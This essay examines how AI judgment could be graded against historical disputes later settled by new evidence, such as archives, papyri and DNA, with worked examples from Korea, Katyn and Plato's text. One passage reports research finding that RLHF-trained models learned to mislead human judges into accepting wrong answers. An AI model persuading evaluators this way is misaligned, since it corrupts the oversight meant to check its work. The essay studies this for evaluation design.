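# Testing AI judgment on historical questions settled by later evidence

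## What does it mean to test AI judgment with answers that arrive later?

Historians argue over many questions that the surviving evidence cannot settle, such as whether a king died of fever or poison, or whether a government knew of an attack in advance. Occasionally, new evidence from a newly opened archive or DNA from a tooth settles one of these questions and shows which earlier answers were right. Delayed ground truth is a correct answer that becomes known only after the judgment being tested has been made.

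An examiner can use the same evidence to grade an AI system. The examiner gives a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) only the evidence available before the discovery, records its answer, and compares it with what was discovered. Nobody needs to have known the truth when the model answered. Such a test could in principle detect superhuman judgment, meaning answers more accurate than those of the best available human experts working from the same evidence. No published benchmark (a standard set of test questions) appears to use declassified records or ancient DNA this way yet. The existing evidence comes from related tests, most of them about forecasting or scientific research.

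### The grading problem

Most benchmarks work like school exams, in which someone writes questions with known answers and grades responses against them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this breaks down as models improve. The paper calls the result the "post-comprehension regime", in which people cannot do at least one of the following: reliably write questions hard enough to tell the best models apart, check a proposed answer, assess a long answer as a whole, or tell a hard question from a badly posed one. Its examples come from mathematics, where some test problems take an expert hours or days. An open dispute about the past has no answer key to begin with, however capable the model is.

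A panel of historians could still read the model's argument and grade its quality, but graders who know less than the model can't reliably tell a better answer from a persuasive wrong one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that rewards a model for answers people approve of, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the models' answers. The training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading-comprehension test and by 18.3% on a programming test. The effect may differ in size for historians who have a month to judge, but any training that rewards approval puts the same pressure on a model to be convincing.

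Models have also become very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The advantage seems to come from producing more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and length. A grader could easily mistake the amount of information for command of the evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also raises the worry that people who believe a system knows more than they do will defer to it when they should not.

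*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) scored persuasiveness and correctness separately, which shows where they differ. It gave models 500 tasks about AI research, such as picking the research direction most likely to gain momentum, and let them use only papers from before a cutoff date. One score measured how well an answer matched what later papers showed. Another used a statistical model fitted to human ratings to estimate how persuasive a reviewer would find the answer. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 worked inside a research agent (software that has the model search and reason in several steps), persuasiveness rose from 0.688 to 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the match with later research rose only from 0.619 to 0.640. This result comes from one agent design, and the same design raised both scores by about the same amount with another model, GLM-4.6.

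One research plan scored 0.892 for how well earlier evidence supported its decisions but only 0.200 for matching what followed, because it ranked last the problem that the reference answer ranked first. A reviewer without the later papers would have seen that the plan was well sourced but would have missed this mismatch.

### Three sources of correct answers

Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), observes that persuasion is easier to measure than persuasion towards the truth. Measuring the latter requires an answer that does not depend on the grader's opinion. The AI researcher Owain Evans, in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, lists three sources of such "gold standard" examples: current humans, algorithms and historical data. Evans explicitly says only that human judging can be hard. Algorithms and historical data also fail, in ways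 that partly follow from difficulties Evans raises elsewhere in the talk.

People today are open to persuasion, and their expertise is narrow. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) observe that a specialist can often rule out an answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a case is not heart disease without knowing what it is. The paper uses such exclusions to estimate a model's accuracy. If every question has K options, and the model avoids the excluded option a fraction q of the time, its estimated accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). The estimate is right on average, but for a model that gets half of its four-option questions right, it takes five times as many exclusions as known answers to reach the same precision. The method also requires someone who can confidently exclude an option. When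 the only options are fever and poison, excluding one identifies the other, so a specialist who could do that would already have settled the dispute.

Algorithms work where rules fix the outcome. A program can compute who won a game of Go, but not how a king died. Evans groups models that imitate human raters with these algorithms, and such models make errors of their own. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists several, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and to the position of an answer. It notes that most evaluation pipelines either treat these models' verdicts as ground truth or correct them with rules of thumb.

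Algorithms can also look for mistakes instead of certifying answers. Marro and colleagues accept an answer if rival models fail to find a specific error in it that a person can check, such as a counterexample to one step of a proof. They acknowledge that an answer that survives this process may still be wrong, and that the approach suits fields where wrong answers contain checkable errors. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* proposes looking for contradictions among a model's answers. This has a similar limit, because a false account of a king's death can be consistent and cite every chronicle accurately.

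The remaining option is historical data, the basis of the talk's main proposal, a "vintage model" trained only on text written before a chosen date. If the training text stops in 2019, anything that happened afterwards can be used to test the model. Evans notes that a model might need 50 trillion words, while less text survives from earlier periods, and that later knowledge leaks into old collections through metadata and people's choices about what to keep. Disputed questions pose a further problem, which more clean text would not solve. Old text records what people wrote, and they wrote conflicting accounts of a disputed death, so a model could correctly predict what the next chronicle says without finding out how the king died. Delayed ground truth is therefore limited to questions that some later find settled.

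### The parts of a test item

A test item needs more than a question and an answer, because the result depends heavily on what the model could have seen. The question date is the date at which the model must reason from what was then known. The permitted evidence is whatever the model may consult, ideally only a frozen evidence set, which is a fixed collection of dated sources. The deciding evidence is the later document, genome or find that people take to settle the question. Resolution is the ruling, under criteria written in advance, that the question has a given answer.

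*ForeSci* has almost this structure. Tian and colleagues define each item by a question, a cutoff date, a collection of literature published up to that date, and a type of task. They hide the later evidence until grading. They also require that the answer can be inferred from what was available at the time, and historical questions need the same requirement. If nothing known in 2024 bears on how the king died, a correct answer is luck and the item doesn't measure judgment.

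Deciding evidence is easy to confuse with resolution, which is the ruling based on that evidence. For example, someone who concludes from a genome that the king died of disease is making a ruling that goes beyond the facts about the DNA. Somebody has to write down beforehand what would justify that ruling.

### Retrodiction, recall and forecasting

The model's answer to such an item is a retrodiction, or a prediction about a past fact that the predictor does not yet know. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predicting the Past* that historians make retrodictions all the time, often without saying so, whenever they fill a gap in the record with what they think happened. Gill and colleagues distinguish retrodiction from counterfactual history, which constructs a past that never took place. A retrodiction is about the actual past, so a new document can show it to be wrong.

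Recall is different from retrodiction, but the two are hard to tell apart. A model that says "The king died of fever" is retrodicting if it has only the old chronicles to go on, and recalling if its training data includes the laboratory report. The wording of the answer doesn't show which it did.

Forecasting concerns events that have not yet happened at the question date. Some of a forecaster's uncertainty is about the world itself, since a close election might really go either way. In retrodiction, the fact is already fixed and may have left traces, so the uncertainty lies in the evidence. Pastcasting falls between the two. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, uses the word for having a system forecast questions that have already resolved, from inside a reconstructed earlier moment. For example, predicting a 2022 election as if from 2021 is pastcasting, while explaining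 a death in 1487 as if from 2024 is retrodiction. Both require the examiner to hide an answer that already exists or may soon exist, so experience with pastcasting is useful for testing retrodiction, though it does not show whether a model that reads opinion polls well can also weigh a chronicle written by a hostile source.

### An invented example

Take an imaginary king, Osric, who fell ill after a banquet in 1487 and died sixteen days later. His brother took the throne. In one account, the brother gave him arsenic; in the other, Osric died of enteric fever, a bacterial infection.

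The question date is 31 December 2024, and the frozen evidence set contains what a historian could have read that day. A chronicle written forty years after the death for a rival branch of the family accuses the brother. An ambassador's letter from the week before the banquet mentions fever in the city. A physician's notes describe vomiting and stomach pain, which fit either cause. The examiner writes down that the question will resolve to fever if a published study of the king's teeth recovers the genome of a bacterium that causes enteric fever.

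The model's training cutoff is in mid-2024, so its training data should contain nothing from after that date. The model reads the sources and gives more weight to the ambassador than to the chronicle, because the ambassador had no stake in the succession. It assigns a 70% probability to fever and 30% to poison, and the examiner time-stamps the answer. In 2026 a laboratory publishes the genome of such a bacterium from one of Osric's teeth, and the item resolves to fever.

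The usual way to score such an answer is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Code the outcome as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the gap. The model gave fever 70%, so its score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A model that had put 70% on poison, leaving 30% for fever, would have scored (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Over many questions the Brier score is the average of these squared gaps, and lower is better. Complete confidence in the right answer scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong one scores 1, and a model that says 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Some authors add up the gaps for both possible answers, which doubles all these numbers.)

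Squaring the gap rewards a model for stating its real degree of belief. If that belief is p and the model states s, its expected score under p is (s − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when s equals p. A model whose real degree of belief is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%. A contest over probabilities needs a rule with this property. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes one such contest, in which five university-based groups competed for a US intelligence research agency to produce the most accurate probability forecasts.

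Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the stated things turn out to be true. Of all the answers to which a model gives 70%, about 70% should be right. Osric's case alone cannot show this, since a sound judge and a lucky guesser would both score 0.09. A model can also be well calibrated while knowing nothing about the disputes it is judging. If half the disputes in a set resolve each way, a model that answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers give no information about which way any particular dispute will resolve.

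The Osric item is also flawed because it could only be settled in favor of fever. A genome could establish the fever, but the lack of one could not establish the poison, because ancient DNA often doesn't survive. If the teeth had yielded nothing, the question would have stayed open and the model would have received no score. In a collection of such items, a model that always answered "fever" would get every scored item right, so the selection of cases matters as much as the scoring.

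### What the method promises, and what it needs

Whoever scored Osric's item didn't need an opinion about fifteenth-century politics, and the model's prose couldn't affect the score. Because the grader doesn't have to be competent in the subject, the method should work even when no living historian can follow the model's reasoning.

This kind of test grades only the answer, though. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) illustrates the limitation with a small formal example. Each solution to a problem has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes twenty possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final answer can sort them into ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. No rubric applied only to final answers can sort them more finely, however long it is. A Brier score has the same limitation, so a model that chose fever because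 it distrusts all chronicles would also have scored 0.09. Over many varied items, good reasoning should score better than bad reasoning, but a handful of items will not separate them.

These questions test a model's judgment only if it did not already know the answers. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the consequences of advanced AI, speaks of answers that the training data has "spoiled". Telling the model to disregard what it knows is a poor remedy. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested whether models given that instruction behave like models that truly lack the later knowledge, and found that they do not.

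The answer must also be reliable. If the tooth came from another man's grave, a good judgment gets a bad mark. The scorer is unlikely to notice the error, because scoring is designed to rely only on that answer.

Finally, the test needs enough cases that are reasonably independent of one another. Shulman points out that there is only one history to learn from. A model that learns whether there was a recession in 2008 has also learned something about unemployment and health in those years, whereas the working lives of a million people provide many nearly independent facts. Disputes that a single archive settles are correlated in the same way as the economic figures, so ten questions about one cabinet meeting may provide little more evidence than one. Some questions will never be resolved, because wars destroyed the records or the people involved wrote nothing down. Gill and colleagues therefore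 advise historians to concentrate on questions with a reasonable prospect of an answer, such as those about government files that already have a release date.

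## Has human judgment about the past been graded this way?

Later finds have shown many historians and language scholars to be right or wrong, but hardly anyone has tallied how often they were right. Gill and colleagues propose a way to do so in *Predicting the Past* but report no results. The rest of the record consists of cases in which scholars published their judgments before the evidence turned up, plus one large statistical study of diplomatic cables.

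### A proposal for retrodiction tournaments

The article appeared in the *American Historical Review* in December 2025. Its nine authors include specialists in history and international relations and several psychologists. One of them, Philip Tetlock, is known for tournaments in the 1980s and 1990s in which experts made nearly 30,000 forecasts about world events. The article proposes that historians make similar forecasts about gaps in the record. A historian would predict what the missing documents would show if they became public, give a level of confidence, and explain the reasoning.

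In 2006 the historian Robert Self concluded that the quarrel over Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively ended in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt grew close. Gill and colleagues count this as an implicit retrodiction, because no direct evidence supported it. In 2022 David Gill, one of the nine, published archival research showing that the debts, which Britain still has not paid, caused diplomatic tension for decades after 1940. Gill thus graded Self's claim sixteen years after it was published, but he had written a competing account, and the two had not agreed beforehand on what would count as an end to the quarrel.

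The article argues that explicit retrodiction would let rival historians agree in advance which discovery would count against each of them. A historian could also learn whether an interpretation holds beyond the documents that inspired it. With enough examples, researchers could compare ways of thinking. In forecasting, "hedgehogs", who explain the world through one big idea, did no better than random guessing, while "foxes", who draw on many ideas, showed modest foresight. Nobody knows whether foxes are also better at predicting the past. The article suggests checking the works of the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm, who thought that much of what scholars wrote before the Soviet archives opened would have to be "junked".

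The article considers three objections besides the risk that the missing evidence never appears. The first is that historical cases differ too much for lessons from one to apply to another. The article replies that only testing can show whether they do. That is fair, though if skill does not carry over, a tournament will show only who did well on one set of documents. Other critics may say that historians revise their work anyway. Some do. Veronica Wedgwood, for example, published a life of the Earl of Strafford in 1935 and a rewritten one in 1961, after new evidence had emerged. But such revisions are rare and seldom explain where the first version went wrong. The third objection is that historians may fear being caught in a mistake, but they already run that risk whenever they guess implicitly.

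The simplest way to start is to end an article with a list of predictions, as the political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth did in 2000 for what further archives should show about the Soviet retreat at the end of the Cold War. A historian can also publish predictions in a report before visiting an archive. Or anyone can check guesses in old books, though many will be too vague to mark and few will come with a stated confidence.

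A tournament would produce more data. The organizers would collect recently released documents that the participants have not seen, supply some context, and ask what the documents show. Participants could choose among a few options or answer freely, and the organizers would record their answers, reasoning and confidence. Non-experts could take part too, which would show how much expertise helps. Since the organizers already hold the documents, nobody has to wait decades for a result. The design depends on participants not having read the documents, which is a safer assumption about historians than about a language model.

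Gill and colleagues do not expect high scores. They cite a project in which social scientists forecast how depression, prejudice and political polarization would change in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The experts were no more accurate than a sample of ordinary Americans.

### Why the prediction has to be on record

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning how something turned out, that one had expected it. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Later they asked the same students to recall their estimates. Because the researchers had the original answers, they could see that students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to the things they believed had happened.

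Professional training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Gill and colleagues quote Aroop Mukharji and Richard Zeckhauser, who suggest that historians, like everyone else, underplay uncertainty when they explain events. This matters because any claim that a model has superhuman judgment needs an expert baseline, which is a record of how human specialists answered the same questions. Historians who have already heard about the genome in King Osric's tooth cannot provide that baseline by saying what they would have thought.

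The essay *Retrospective forecasting* recommends something close to this, although for a different purpose. It asks what chance the Confederacy had, on the eve of the Battle of Gettysburg in 1863, of winning the American Civil War. The forecaster may use today's understanding of how wars work, but only facts from before the battle. The aim is to learn which general theories make the known course of history likely. The essay concedes that knowledge of the outcome can slip into the forecaster's model, but treats this as ordinary overfitting (tailoring a model too closely to the cases it was built on) that needs no special attention. The problem needs much more attention when the purpose is to grade judgment, because a forecaster who knows who won can't easily tell which parts of their understanding came from knowing it.

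The essay also mentions a better record, the prices at which investors in Amsterdam traded Confederate bonds during the war. A researcher can work out from these prices what odds the investors gave the Confederacy of surviving to repay its debts. The investors may have been badly wrong, but they could not change the prices afterward.

### Saussure's lost sounds

A famous success of this kind comes from linguistics. At 21, the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure published a study, dated 1879, of the vowels of Proto-Indo-European, the unwritten ancestor of Greek, Latin, Sanskrit and most European languages. Linguists reconstruct its sounds by comparing its descendants.

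Saussure started from a regular pattern in Greek, where the root *leip-*, "leave", has a shorter form, *lip-*, in which the *e* has dropped out. Other roots seemed to behave differently, with a long vowel alternating with a short one, as in *stā-* and *sta-*, "stand". Saussure proposed that these had once followed the same pattern. If the long form had been *steA-*, with *A* standing for a sound that later disappeared, then dropping the *e* would leave *stA-*. The sequence *eA* became long *ā*, and *A* by itself became short *a*. He proposed a second lost sound to explain long *ō*. No Indo-European language known at the time had preserved either one as a separate sound, and many leading linguists rejected the idea.

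Saussure died in 1913. Two years later Bedřich Hrozný announced that Hittite, the language of clay tablets from ancient Anatolia, was Indo-European. In 1927 Jerzy Kuryłowicz pointed out that Hittite had a consonant, usually written *ḫ*, in places where Saussure's theory required a lost sound. The Hittite word for "protect", for example, is *paḫš-*, while the related Latin word *pāstor*, "shepherd", has a long *ā*.

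The match was incomplete. Saussure had thought of the lost sounds as somewhat vowel-like, but the Hittite sound is a consonant. The Danish linguist Hermann Möller had proposed consonants soon after Saussure's book came out, so he deserves part of the credit. Most specialists now reconstruct three such sounds where Saussure had two, and Hittite has no *ḫ* for one of the three. Someone relying on Saussure's theory would have correctly answered that a sound was missing from the root for "protect", but would have done worse on a question about what kind of sound it was.

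The case also shows only that this kind of reasoning could succeed, not how reliable it was. Nineteenth-century linguists made many claims about the parent language, and textbooks include Saussure's because Hittite confirmed it. But the same tablets also surprised linguists, because Hittite has no separate feminine gender, although the standard reconstruction gave the parent language one. Specialists have argued over whether Hittite lost it or never had it. Measuring how often linguists were right would require listing everything they had inferred before 1915 and judging each inference.

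### Corrections to Greek texts

Editors of ancient Greek literature come closer to having such a list. Most of what survives reached them through medieval manuscripts, which scribes had copied from earlier copies, adding mistakes each time. Where the text looks wrong, an editor may propose a correction, called a conjecture. *Text and Context in Transcribing Papyri* describes a conjecture as a prediction that if a good text of the author is ever found, it will contain the proposed words. Since the nineteenth century, excavators and dealers in Egypt have supplied many papyri, often a thousand years older than the manuscripts, that editors can use to test such predictions.

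In 1904 Frederic Kenyon surveyed 189 papyri of works that also survive in manuscripts, including 109 of Homer. He concluded that, on the whole, the papyri supported the traditional text against editors' conjectural corrections. By 1919, when *The Value of Papyri for the Textual Criticism of Extant Greek Authors* appeared, scholars had nearly 300 more.

For one author there is now something like a tally. Curtolo (2021), in *Notes on the papyri of Plato and the constitution of the text*, collected about 1,070 readings from 130 papyri of Plato and sorted them into lists. Curtolo concludes that the papyri contradict conjectures much more often than they confirm them, but prints no totals. The result depends on how one counts the entries:

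| How the entries are counted | Confirmed | Contradicted | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By passage, where the papyrus has a correct new reading | 16 | 22 | 42% |
| By passage, adding new readings that are merely as good as the old | 23 | 22 | 51% |
| As in the first row, but with every contradicted proposal counted separately | 16 | about 40 | just under 30% |

The last row differs because several editors often tried to repair the same passage. At one point in the *Symposium*, scholars had proposed four different replacements for a single word, and the papyrus has the word they wanted to replace. The lists support "much more often" if we count proposals, but they don't really support it if we count passages. Neither count adjusts for difficulty, and many of the confirmed corrections are small. Two change only the mark that shows whether a word begins with an *h*.

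Individual editors had mixed records. The French scholar Henri Estienne, whose edition of Plato appeared in 1578, changed the endings of two verbs in the *Symposium*. A papyrus published in 1908 has the endings he proposed. He also wanted to delete a preposition a few lines later, but the papyrus includes it. The modern editor John Burnet had accepted conjectures in ten passages of the dialogue, all of which the papyrus contradicted. In a second edition, he went back to the older text in all ten.

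A papyrus is also only a copy, and its scribe could make mistakes. *Methodological Reflections on the Text and Action of Sophocles' Tereus* (Olson, 2020) discusses a case where this matters. The play survives only in fragments, including a speech about the misery of married women that a later anthology preserved. Most manuscripts of the anthology say that some brides go to "true" homes, which makes no sense. Joseph Scaliger, who died in 1609, proposed "joyless". A papyrus published in 2016 has "strange", which differs from the Greek for "true" by one letter. Scaliger was right that "true" was an error, but apparently chose the wrong replacement. Olson points out that the papyrus proves only that some copies in second-century Egypt had "strange". He still prefers that reading, partly because Scaliger's word is not securely attested anywhere else in Greek.

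The same papyrus tested guesses about the plot. It seems to confirm that the speaker is Procne, the wife of King Tereus. It also shows that the chorus is already on stage, so the speech cannot have opened the play. Many earlier reconstructions now look false. But the new lines also prompted new confident guesses. The scholar Patrick Finglass used them to place the speech "almost certainly" in the first episode, and Olson objected that nothing rules out the second.

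Even the Plato lists leave out conjectures that nobody preserved, and scholars have had a motive for preserving the good ones. *Unpublished Conjectures at Leiden* quotes the classicist M. L. West's advice that confirmed conjectures "deserve to be recorded as such, for the honour of their authors". West's other reason for recording them was that they show correcting texts is worthwhile, but they can't show this if editors record successes more carefully than failures. The Leiden article also gives a warning that applies equally to language models. It is not always clear which manuscripts a scholar could have seen, so an apparently inspired guess may be something the scholar had read.

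Harry Hine, who edited Seneca's *Natural Questions*, describes other influences on the count in *On 'Confirmed Conjectures'*. He recalls taking particular care to record such cases and notes that not every editor gives this the same priority. The early printed editions of Seneca's book also relied on poor manuscripts, and better ones were found or recognized only much later. In the meantime, Erasmus and other gifted critics had plenty of simple errors to correct. An author with a bad early edition can therefore yield many confirmed conjectures even if the critics showed no unusual skill.

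### Two million diplomatic cables

A complete list does exist for a different kind of judgment, that of how important an event seems at the time. In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma and three colleagues studied 1,952,029 cables sent between the US State Department and its posts abroad from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record of American foreign policy. The study tested whether the cables that seemed important at the time were the ones the historians chose. The collection covers travel schedules and embassy parties as well as wars, so the test includes the cables the historians left out.

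To estimate how important each cable had seemed, two historians read hundreds of them and picked out 22 labels that diplomats had attached, such as secrecy levels and requests for the attention of the secretary of state. Each label raised or lowered the cable's score. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution. The score's correlation with the chance of being chosen was 0.89 in a sample with equal numbers of chosen and unchosen cables, but only 0.45 in the full collection. A test built from equal numbers of important and unimportant cases will therefore overstate how well a method works.

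Across the full collection, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be chosen than the lowest-scoring ones. Scientific American reported this as a weak correspondence and quoted Matthew Connelly, one of the researchers, on "a kind of narcissism of the present". But the average cable had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen, and four percentage points is more than forty times that. The diplomats' labels were therefore informative, though still a poor guide to any particular cable.

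The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including their text, and tested it on those from 1979. Historians had chosen 168 of that year's roughly 322,000 cables. At its best setting, the score built from labels selected 770 cables, including 17 of the 168. The model selected 200, including 27 of the 168. A random draw of 200 would contain about 0.1 chosen cables on average. Both methods therefore did far better than chance, but each missed more than four-fifths of the cables the historians chose. Only three of the chosen cables were found by both methods.

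Some of these errors may come from the answer key. Risi and Sharma and their colleagues read the model's 173 false alarms and found that 83 dealt with the same subjects as its correct picks. The government historians could not read every cable, and when several covered one negotiation, they had no reason to print them all. The labels are also an imperfect record of judgment. A diplomat who marked a cable for the secretary of state wanted it to get attention that day and was not predicting what historians would think in thirty years.

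A deeper difficulty is that an event's importance depends on what happens after it. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that, for this reason, even an ideal chronicler who knew everything that had happened so far could not tell which events would prove significant. The study largely supports Danto. Among the cables the historians chose, the one the model scored second-lowest belonged to a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified, and its sender had filed it as administrative. It matters to historians now because of how gay rights developed afterwards, and the official who treated it as routine was not mistaken about any fact available at the time.

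## Which disputes have declassified records settled?

A released government file often shows who approved a decision and when, but it can't show whether an event was important. Between 1990 and 1995, as the Cold War ended, Moscow and Washington opened files that answered several famous questions of the first kind. Four of these cases are good templates for test items but would be poor items themselves, because the answers have been in print for about thirty years and any current model was almost certainly trained on them.

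### Who started the Korean War?

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The US government saw the invasion as Soviet aggression, probably meant to test Western resolve, and early historians mostly agreed. *Soviet Aims in Korea and the Origins of the Korean War, 1945-1950* (Weathersby, 1993) sets out the rival views. David Rees called the invasion a "Soviet war plan", and David Dallin wrote that Stalin "planned, prepared and initiated" it. Adam Ulam thought Stalin had probably ordered it to keep China dependent on Moscow. Bruce Cumings argued in 1990 that the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, could have acted without Moscow, and left open whether the North was responding to an attack from the South.

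The public evidence was consistent with all these views. Historians knew that the Soviet Union had armed the North, that both Korean governments wanted to reunify the country under their own rule, and that Washington had refused the South offensive weapons because it feared the South would invade the North. But they had no Soviet documents about the decision.

The first important release was a secret history of the Korean War that the Soviet foreign ministry had written in 1966. According to it, Kim repeatedly asked Stalin and Mao to support an invasion, Stalin finally agreed during Kim's visit to Moscow in March and April 1950, and Mao agreed in May. The telegrams it cited were still secret, but Weathersby trusted it because the ministry was unlikely to contradict the official Soviet account without good evidence. In June 1994 President Yeltsin gave South Korea a set of high-level documents,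 which Seoul published the next month (Los Angeles Times, *Mao, Stalin Gave Kim OK to Wage War, Documents Say*). About 1,200 pages from the Kremlin's archive followed.

No earlier historian was right about everything:

| Question | Answer from the Soviet records | How earlier views compare |
|---|---|---|
| Did Stalin approve the invasion beforehand? | Yes | Rees, Dallin and Ulam were right. Cumings had thought Moscow's influence minimal. |
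| Whose idea was it? | Kim's | Rees, Dallin and Ulam were wrong. Cumings was right that the North had aims of its own. |
| Who drafted the battle plan? | Soviet military advisers | This fits Rees and Dallin, though they also thought the war was Stalin's idea. |
| Did Stalin approve because he expected the US to stay out? | Weathersby concludes that he did, but historians still disagree | Cumings had called the idea "nonsense". |

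"Did Stalin start the Korean War?" would be a bad test question because the same documents support both a yes and a no. An examiner would have to ask separately whether Stalin approved the war, initiated it and planned it.

The date given for Stalin's decision also changed as more documents appeared. In 1993 Weathersby placed the turn in Stalin's policy in the spring of 1950. The later release included *Telegram from Stalin to Shtykov* (Stalin, 1950), dated 30 January, in which Stalin told his ambassador to let Kim know that he was "ready to help him in this matter", though it needed "large preparation". Shtykov replied in *Ciphered Telegram, Shtykov to Comrade Stalin* (1950) that Kim received this "with great satisfaction". An examiner using the 1993 date might have marked "January" wrong.

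Historians still dispute why Stalin kept the Soviet delegate away when the UN Security Council voted to defend South Korea. In August 1950 he wrote to Klement Gottwald, the Czechoslovak president, that he had wanted to give the Americans "a free hand" to commit "more foolishness", and that the war was distracting them from Europe. In the Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, two historians interpret this message differently. Donggil Kim concludes that Stalin wanted the United States to fight in Korea. William Stueck thinks he was reassuring a nervous ally after events had gone badly. Kim objects that North Korea was still winning in August, so Stalin had little to excuse.

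Stueck's interpretation fits Stalin's behavior better. Weathersby found that the Soviet foreign ministry had no response ready for an American intervention when the war began, and that the day after the invasion, Soviet ships received orders to return to their own defense zone. A summary of Stalin's talks with Kim in April 1950 has also surfaced. In an interview for American RadioWorks' *Stalin's Go-ahead*, Weathersby describes Stalin telling Kim that the international situation had changed, partly because the Communists had won in China. But Weathersby points out in *New Russian Documents on the Korean War* that the Kremlin's released records are sparse for April to June 1950, when Stalin and Kim prepared the invasion.

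Archives can also contradict each other. Beijing published a telegram dated 2 October 1950 in which Mao tells Stalin that China has decided to send troops to Korea. The Russian archive has a message of the same date in which Mao hesitates, according to The Moscow Times' *Archives Show Stalin Urged Mao to Risk World War*. The historian Shen Zhihua later argued that the Chinese text was a draft that Mao never sent. The answer to when Mao decided would have depended on which archive opened first.

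### Who killed the Polish officers at Katyn?

In April 1943 Germany announced that it had found mass graves of Polish officers in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk in western Russia. The Soviet army had captured these men after invading eastern Poland in 1939. Germany accused the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, of shooting them in the spring of 1940. The Soviet Union replied that German troops had shot them in the autumn of 1941, after overrunning the area.

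Both the German and Soviet governments produced witnesses and forensic reports. In *Lenin's Brain*, Gregory describes the German inquiry, which interviewed witnesses and exhumed bodies that bore the marks of NKVD executions. Nazi propagandists publicized the results to divide Poland's exiled government from Moscow. After retaking Smolensk, the Soviet Union set up the Burdenko Commission. According to a Hoover Institution account, the commission also exhumed bodies and interviewed more than a hundred witnesses, which gave its false report "a veneer of credibility". Someone who judged by the number of witnesses, or by which government was fighting on the better side, could easily have blamed the wrong one.

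The date when the officers at Katyn were killed could show who killed them, because the Soviet Union controlled the area in 1940 and Germany controlled it in 1941. The officers' families had stopped receiving letters in the spring of 1940. *The Katyn Forest Massacre*, a US House committee report published in 1952, collected testimony from survivors, visitors to the graves and medical experts, and concluded that the Soviet Union was responsible.

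Moscow admitted in April 1990 that the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, had carried out the Katyn massacre, and in October 1992 it released the order. Beria (1940), who headed the NKVD, described the Polish prisoners to Stalin as "sworn enemies of Soviet authority" in *Order for the Katyn Massacre* and proposed shooting them. Stalin and three other members of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, signed the memo. Notes in the margin record that two more were in favor.

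These papers settle who ordered the killing, but not exactly where it took place. Fischer's *Stalin's Killing Field*, an article in a CIA journal, reports later evidence that the NKVD shot many of the men in its Smolensk headquarters and at a slaughterhouse, and perhaps only some in the forest. Sources also differ on the memo's date. The published translation gives 5 March 1940, while *Soviet Politburo order for the NKVD to murder Polish Pows and Detainees* (2020), from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), gives 2 March for the memo and 5 March for its approval. A question about dates should therefore allow a few days' error.

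Katyn would be an easier test than Korea. By 1952 the public evidence already pointed strongly to the right answer, and mainly the Soviet government and its allies kept the dispute going. A question like this could reveal a model that gives too much weight to official statements, but it probably wouldn't distinguish a good historian from an excellent one.

### Warheads in Cuba and the Rosenberg case

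During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American planes photographed short-range Soviet rocket launchers that could fire either nuclear or conventional warheads. US intelligence never confirmed that any nuclear warheads were on the island, and President Kennedy's advisers planned a possible invasion without knowing whether there were any. At a conference in Havana in January 1992, the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov revealed that Soviet forces had brought nuclear warheads for these launchers. Soviet documents later indicated that there were nearly a hundred tactical, or battlefield, nuclear warheads.

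Gribkov also said that the Soviet commander in Cuba had authority to use the tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion. He was right that the weapons were there but apparently wrong about the authority. The documents include a draft order delegating it, which the defense minister never signed, and an order of 27 October forbidding any use without Moscow's approval. No document can show what the commander would have done if American troops had landed.

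A smaller set of records settled whether Julius Rosenberg was a Soviet agent. The United States executed him and his wife, Ethel, in 1953 for conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. Their defenders said the government had framed them, and the public case against them relied heavily on testimony from Ethel's brother, who had admitted spying himself. In July 1995 the US government began to release the Venona decrypts, Soviet intelligence cables from the 1940s that American codebreakers had partly read. The cables show that Julius was a Soviet agent and recruited others.

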